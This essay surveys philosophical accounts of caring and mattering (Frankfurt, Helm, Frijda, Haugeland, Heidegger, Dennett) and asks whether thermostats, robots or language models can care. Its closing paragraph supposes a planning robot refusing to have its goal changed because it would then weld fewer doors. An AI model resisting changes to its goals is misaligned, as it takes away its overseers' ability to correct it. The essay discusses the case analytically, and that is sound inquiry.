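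The philosopher Harry Frankfurt suggested a different repair in 1971, when he argued that people have desires about their own desires. The woman wants news of her former husband but also wants to stop wanting it. If a goal counts only when the agent wants to have it, the photographs are not important to her. The clerk's target doesn't count either, because he has no view on whether he should have one.

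It is unclear why the higher desire should have this authority. Suppose the clerk returns from a training course with a vague wish to be more committed to his target. That wish may matter to him as little as the target did, and backing it with a third wish would raise the same question again. Machines can also have goals about goals. A heating system has one if a second controller lowers the thermostat's setting at night, but few people would say this makes the temperature matter to the system. A dog presumably has no opinion about its own desires, yet whether its owner comes home seems to matter to it.

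Counting only goals that serve survival would exclude the thermostat, the clerk's target and the nightly search, but it would also exclude Tom's good name and the father's reason for running into the burning house.

It works better to combine conditions, requiring the agent both to be willing to make sacrifices for the goal and to want to have it. This gives the right answer in the first three cases, but not for the dog. It also leaves Nora's case unsolved, because no condition on goals can help when there is nothing to achieve.

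### Being open to loss

Frankfurt (1982), in *The importance of what we care about*, offers an account of caring that does not require a goal. The essay, which gave its title to a 1988 book, starts from the fact that we are "creatures to whom things matter". Frankfurt thinks that philosophers have tried to explain too much with the idea of wanting, which he later called "heavily overburdened, and a bit limp" (quoted in *The Reasons of Love*, Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews). He adds the ideas of what we care about, what is important to us, and what we love.

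Caring about something has to last longer than a moment, unlike wanting an ice cream. For Frankfurt, to care about something is to guide oneself by it over time. It is also to be invested in it, so that the person gains when it does well and loses when it does badly. The clerk would lose nothing if his target disappeared overnight. But Nora has been loyal to Tom for thirty years, and a lie about him hurts her whether or not she can answer it.

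The woman looking for news of her former husband is harder to classify, because the search has shaped her evenings for years and what she finds can hurt her. Frankfurt would say that she isn't guiding herself, but is being moved by a desire she doesn't accept as her own. People who care deeply can also be unable to do otherwise, which he calls volitional necessity. *Book Review*, a summary of the 1988 book, explains that someone under this kind of necessity doesn't typically feel that it has overcome her will, because she experiences it as her will. This is true of a father who cannot bring himself to abandon his child, whereas the woman feels overcome when she cannot close her laptop.

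Frankfurt distinguishes what a person cares about from what is important to her. A vitamin may be important to someone who has never heard of it, because she will fall ill without it. He holds that a thing is important because of the difference it makes. But nearly everything makes some difference, including unimportant things such as a breeze that moves her hair, so the difference must itself be important. Frankfurt recognises that this makes the definition circular.

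Frankfurt uses caring to end the circle. Someone who cares about a thing stands to gain or lose depending on what happens to it, so caring about it makes it important to them. Frankfurt imagines a man who cares about not stepping on cracks in the pavement. The man is right that the cracks are important to him, because he cares about them. His mistake is to care about something that isn't worth caring about.

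Other philosophers object that caring can also blind people to what is important. A doctor absorbed in his career may hardly care how his children are doing, and realise years later that they were more important to him than his work. He may then resolve to care, and find for months that listening to them is a chore. Frankfurt could say that the doctor cared all along without noticing, or that the children were important to him because of something else he cared about, as a vitamin is important to someone who cares about his health. If both replies are false, either his children were not important to him at the time or importance has a source other than caring.

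Frankfurt's account describes caring in people well, but it is less useful for deciding whether something else cares. If a thermostat loses a screw or the room loses heat, that is a loss to the thermostat only if something already matters to it. Being open to loss therefore depends on something mattering, so it cannot be used to explain mattering to someone who doubts that anything matters to a machine.

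### One pattern of emotions

In *Emotions and Motivation*, the philosopher Bennett Helm (2009) tries to explain what mattering consists of. He starts from chess computers, which have goals and choose effective ways to reach them, though winning does not matter to them. He says that something has "import" for an agent when it is worth the agent's attention and action. If a clean house has import for a man, he must usually notice when it gets dirty and be ready to clean it. If he hardly ever noticed, his claim to care about it would make no sense.

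Much of this noticing happens through emotions. In Helm's example, he is angry with his children for tracking mud through the house. The children are the target of his anger, which presents them as having done something offensive. The mud is offensive only because he cares about the clean house, which he calls the focus of his anger. Different emotions can have different targets and the same focus.

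Suppose the accusation against Tom had been public. Nora hears that the local paper is preparing an article about old thefts, and she fears it will name him. She is relieved when the article appears without his name. She asks his old firm to correct its records and is disappointed when it refuses. Then she learns that a manager invented the story to protect himself, and she is angry with the manager. Her emotions have different targets (the article, the firm and the manager), but they all have the same focus, which is Tom's good name.

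Helm thinks each of these emotions commits Nora to the others. If she had been afraid of the article but felt no relief when it left Tom out, we would doubt that she had been afraid for him. Perhaps she was worried it would mention her. One missing emotion would not show that she doesn't care, because people get tired or distracted, but a general absence would. Helm calls the pattern rational because, given the earlier emotions, she ought to feel the later ones, and "projectible" because it extends to situations that haven't arisen. He concludes that to have import is to be the focus of such a pattern, which includes desires as well as emotions.

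This account doesn't require an achievable goal. When Nora finds the private letter, her sadness belongs to the same pattern as her earlier fear and anger, even though she can do nothing about it. The clerk has no such pattern around his target, since he isn't afraid of missing it or relieved when he meets it.

In people, judgements are also part of the pattern. Helm's daughter might at first be afraid to present her science project to the whole school, and then decide that it is an exciting opportunity. If she believes this, her fear ought to fade. A feeling can also cast doubt on a judgement. Someone who walks down a strange street at night telling himself that he is perfectly safe, but stays afraid, may have reason to suspect that he is fooling himself. Helm holds that feelings and judgements normally make up one point of view, and that if they conflict badly enough, there is "no clear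 fact of the matter" about what has import for the person.

That seems right in the case of the woman and her former husband. She dreads finding him happy, is relieved when she finds nothing, and judges that none of it matters. The theories that give a definite answer have to leave out either her feelings or her judgement. Archer's view, on which what stands out can express a judgement of what matters, would also have to leave out one or the other.

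Helm's account looks circular. Nora's fear is warranted only if Tom's good name has import for her, but its import consists of a pattern that includes her fear. Helm accepts the circle but denies that it is vicious, on the grounds that import and emotions arise together and neither comes first. A banknote, similarly, is worth something because people accept it, and they accept it because it is worth something. This describes money fairly, but it doesn't explain how a society without money came to have it. In the same way, Helm can say what caring consists of in a creature with emotions, but not how it arises from parts without emotions. He describes emotions from the start as feelings of import. *Constituting import* (Helm, 2009) describes them as being pleased when things go well or pained when they go badly, which assumes that things can go well or badly for the creature.

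In *The Emotions* (1986), the psychologist Nico Frijda argued that an event causes an emotion when it bears on a concern, which he defined as a lasting disposition to want a certain kind of situation to occur or not to occur. Most concerns are inactive most of the time, as a man's concern for his wife might be until the hospital calls.

Frijda's order is better suited to explaining why someone has an emotion, because Nora's concern for Tom existed before the newspaper planned its article. But the explanation is circular if the only evidence for her concern is the fear it is supposed to explain. Psychologists can avoid this by looking for other evidence of the concern, such as what she notices and what she gives up. They would still be assuming an agent that has concerns. A disposition to want the room at 20 degrees sounds very like a thermostat setting, and Frijda's definition doesn't distinguish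 the two.

### Giving a damn

John Haugeland held that understanding language requires caring. He argued in a 1979 paper that the trouble with artificial intelligence was that computers don't give a damn. According to *The Prospects for AI*, a set of teaching notes from Lancaster University, he meant that computers have no sense of self, and so no sense that what happens to them could enlarge or diminish that self. Many stories make sense only to someone who knows what it is like to feel guilty or ashamed. In one of his examples, a translator has to recognise that an incident is embarrassing in order to put the account of it into German.

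Haugeland's view has failed as a prediction about what computers can do, since language models translate embarrassing stories well and can explain what is embarrassing about them. Lemelin (2025), in *Haugeland's understanding*, nevertheless defends the view and applies it to these models. He rejects what he calls additive theories, on which an agent first processes information and then adds caring to it. In his view, care and the ability to take responsibility make understanding possible, so a model could produce a perfect translation without understanding the story. This position is consistent, but no translation, however good, could count against it.

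The idea that an agent must care comes from Martin Heidegger's *Being and Time* (1927), in which "care" (*Sorge* in German) is the basic structure of human existence. Heidegger meant that each of us has to live some life, and that which life we live is an issue for us. He did not mean affection or worry. A carpenter picks up a hammer to drive in a nail, drives in the nail to build a house, and builds houses because being a carpenter is part of who she is. The hammer matters to her because of its place in this chain. Hooke points out in *Heidegger's Concept of Understanding* that the analysis does not end with practical skill. Someone could be very good with hammers even if nothing about who they were depended on it.

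Hubert Dreyfus brought Heidegger into the debate about AI. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, he criticised a famous program that could converse about a display of cubes and pyramids. He thought its limited world made language manageable by cutting language off from its human context. In *The Role of the Body in Intelligent Behavior*, Dreyfus suggested that detached, logical thinking grows out of "lower" forms of intelligence in which the thinker is already involved with the world. He found it ironic that computers at the time were good at logic and bad at recognising patterns. Computers are now good at both, so the order in which they acquire abilities no longer supports him.

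Care helps explain why the letter about Tom matters to Nora. Being his friend is part of who she is. If she read the lie and felt nothing, she would be less of a friend to him, even though nobody would know. The clerk's target is not part of who he is in this way, though it would be if he took pride in his work.

*The Metaphysics We Train* (2026) also draws on Heidegger to conclude that AI systems without care are trapped in whatever they optimise and cannot question their own goals. That overstates the limits on what they can produce, since a language model can criticise almost any goal, including those its developers gave it. The argument is stronger if it says instead that the model has nothing at stake in the criticism. A carpenter who begins to doubt that carpentry was worth thirty years of her life, by contrast, still has that problem when the conversation ends.

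Heidegger treats care as the condition for anything to matter at all, so he doesn't try to explain it in terms of anything simpler. This leaves his followers with little to say about how to tell whether a new kind of system cares. An article in Epoché Magazine (2023) uses Heidegger and Haugeland to argue that engineers might eventually make computers give a damn, if they could make them heed the limits of time and of their own existence. Others use the same two philosophers to argue that language models don't understand anything.

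### Nothing added

Dennett thinks that all these accounts mistake a large difference of degree for a difference in kind. People usually assert a difference in kind by saying that machines don't care. The blog post *Meh bots* (2018) discusses a lecture in which Boden says that robots will not take over because they don't care what happens. The post agrees that no current computer has anything quite like human motives, but objects that Boden does not explain what makes human motives special or why computers couldn't have them.

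In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes how to predict what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and expect it to act accordingly. He calls this the intentional stance. It works on people, on clams, and to a small extent on thermostats. In his view, any system whose behaviour we can reliably predict this way really does have beliefs and desires.

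Dennett does not count everything as an agent. A lectern behaves just as if it wanted to stay where it is, but he excludes it because treating it as an agent tells us nothing we did not already know. He also denies that desires exist only in the observer's mind, because behavior has patterns that are real whether or not anyone notices them. Martians who could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers from physics alone would still miss that he could have placed the same order in countless other ways, by phone or in person, with the same effect on the market.

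Dennett admits that a thermostat is a very poor example of an agent. It has perhaps half a dozen beliefs and fewer desires, and even these are hardly about warmth, because the same device could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. He then imagines giving it an eye to recognise people shivering, an ear to hear their complaints, and enough geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December. It also learns to choose its own fuel, find a reliable supplier and check the draughtproofing. Each addition makes the device harder to use for anything but keeping a room warm. In Dennett's account, such additions eventually lead to us, with "no magic moment" at which a simple thermostat becomes something that really represents the world.

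The argument is mainly about belief, but Dennett (1994) applies it to caring in *Consciousness in Human and Robot Minds*, where he replies to Haugeland by name. Dennett was helping a team at MIT build Cog, an adult-sized humanoid robot. The team planned to cover the exposed motors at Cog's elbows with a sensitive skin that set off alarms, so that Cog would learn not to bump them. Cog would also have a built-in tendency to keep its "mother's" face in view, with graduate students playing the mother.

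Dennett argued that Cog could be "bothered" if its preferences could be frustrated, and "pleased" if they could be satisfied. A sceptic who calls this cartoon pain could say much the same about the pain of a clam or a housefly. We say that things matter to other creatures because those creatures avoid some things, seek others and learn from both, and the same reasons would apply to Cog. Dennett concluded that most of the burden of proof had shifted to the sceptics, who could not meet it just by pointing out that people had made Cog.

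This reply lets Dennett accept much of what the other accounts say. He can agree that Nora guides herself by her loyalty to Tom and that her emotions form a pattern. He can say that these are features of a rich goal, and that the thermostat and the clerk's target lack them. He can also say that a system that feared, hoped and grieved in all the right circumstances would care, without needing anything more. Helm disagrees because he thinks that a mere disposition to react leaves out the fact that Nora ought to feel relieved. But Dennett's stance also relies on what a system ought to believe and want, so this disagreement is smaller than it looks.

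The thermostat and Nora differ even though there is no exact point where one kind of system becomes the other. Night and day differ in the same way. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett suggests a rough dividing line. A single physical mechanism explains everything a thermostat does about temperature. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many different signs, and no single chemical explanation covers just those cases. All they share is that the animal wants food. Nora's fear of an article and her letter to the firm have even less in common physically, but both concern Tom's good name.

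A system can know a great deal and still want very little, though. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, had an extremely complex model of the game and one simple goal. *Desire homuncularism* quotes the philosopher Keith Frankish's description of language models as "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning they know a lot and want almost nothing. Giving the thermostat an eye and some knowledge of geography makes it better informed, but it isn't clear that this makes warmth matter to it any more than before.

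Dennett came to think he had left something out. In Edge's *What Have You Changed Your Mind About?* (2008), he described neurons as agents in a life-or-death struggle inside the brain, and suggested that their competition underlies our emotions. *Desire homuncularism* reports that by 2017 he was suggesting that a real mind may need parts that themselves care in some simpler way. The paper compares a corporation with a volunteer club. A corporation still pursues profit after replacing an employee, but a club's aims come from what its members want, so they may change when it replaces a member.

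This is a real change of view, but it concedes less than it seems to. Dividing the parts into smaller parts must eventually lead to things that don't care at all, so caring still has to arise by degrees from something simpler. *Desire homuncularism* also allows that a machine could have the right organisation. But under the new view, giving a thermostat more senses would no longer be enough to make it more like us, because its parts would also need to have something at stake.

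### A robot that works out its own goals

*Software Agents with Concerns of Their Own* (Botelho, Nunes and colleagues, 2015) describes a program on which these views differ. The program starts by following instructions, without representing any goal. One component carries out the task while another monitors it and tries to infer the task's purpose.

The watching component relies on the assumption that a successful run ends when the agent has reached its goal. It therefore collects everything that was true at the end of every run, and removes whatever was true all along. In an imagined example, a robot welds panels to car doors and fits the doors to cars. Suppose two runs both end with the panel welded and the door fitted, but the torch is in its rack at the end of one and on the floor at the end of the other. The robot concludes that its goal is to have the panel welded and the door fitted.

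The robot then rates events by this goal. Picking up the torch was useful because it made the welding possible. A broken welding station is bad, and damage to a car's engine is unimportant. In the version Botelho and colleagues implemented, another component could adopt the goal and use it to plan. They say the robot discovers its goals "only in the cold sense", meaning that it has the information without any feeling. If it also felt something about the broken station, it would have what they call a phenomenal concern.

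The method can misclassify a side effect as a goal. If the welding station starts cool and is hot at the end of every run, the method lists a hot station as a goal. It also needs a final state, so it could never identify a concern like Nora's, which has no finishing point.

Botelho and colleagues think that things are important to an agent because it recognises its own goals. Nothing is important to a thermostat, or to a bacterium swimming toward sugar, because neither sees itself as having a goal. In their view, the sugar's meaning is in the biologist's mind. This contradicts the theory that self-maintenance gives even a bacterium purposes of its own.

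People's views of their own goals are poor evidence of what they care about. Someone may sincerely believe that she wants to be a lawyer, because she has worked toward it for years and her parents are lawyers. When she gets a place at law school, she counts it as good news, then notices that she feels only dread. She had inferred her goal from her own behaviour, much as the robot did, but she didn't care about it. A dog waiting at the door may care a great deal without having any view of its goals.

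Dennett's opponents would say that the robot is in the lawyer's position without the dread. It can report that a broken station is bad, but it is not afraid beforehand or relieved when someone repairs the station, and nothing about what it is depends on welding doors. It is like the stroke patient who could follow conversations but to whom nothing mattered. For Dennett, the robot has a thin goal, which becomes slightly richer than a thermostat's once the robot starts to plan. Its description of itself adds little unless that description changes what it does. Both sides can therefore agree that the robot cares very little, if at all.

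They would disagree if engineers gave the robot states that worked like fear, relief, disappointment and anger. It would then watch the station more closely after a fault, relax its checks after a repair, and stop relying on a supplier that had sent it bad parts. Dennett would say it was beginning to care about its work. Helm would first want to know whether these states were feelings, and Botelho and colleagues accept that nobody has a test for that.

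If the robot refused to have its goal changed, that would not show that it cares about the goal. A mother would refuse a pill that made her indifferent to her child, even if it promised her a happier life, whereas the clerk would readily accept a new target. But a robot that can plan could work out that it would weld fewer doors with a different goal, and refuse for that reason alone.
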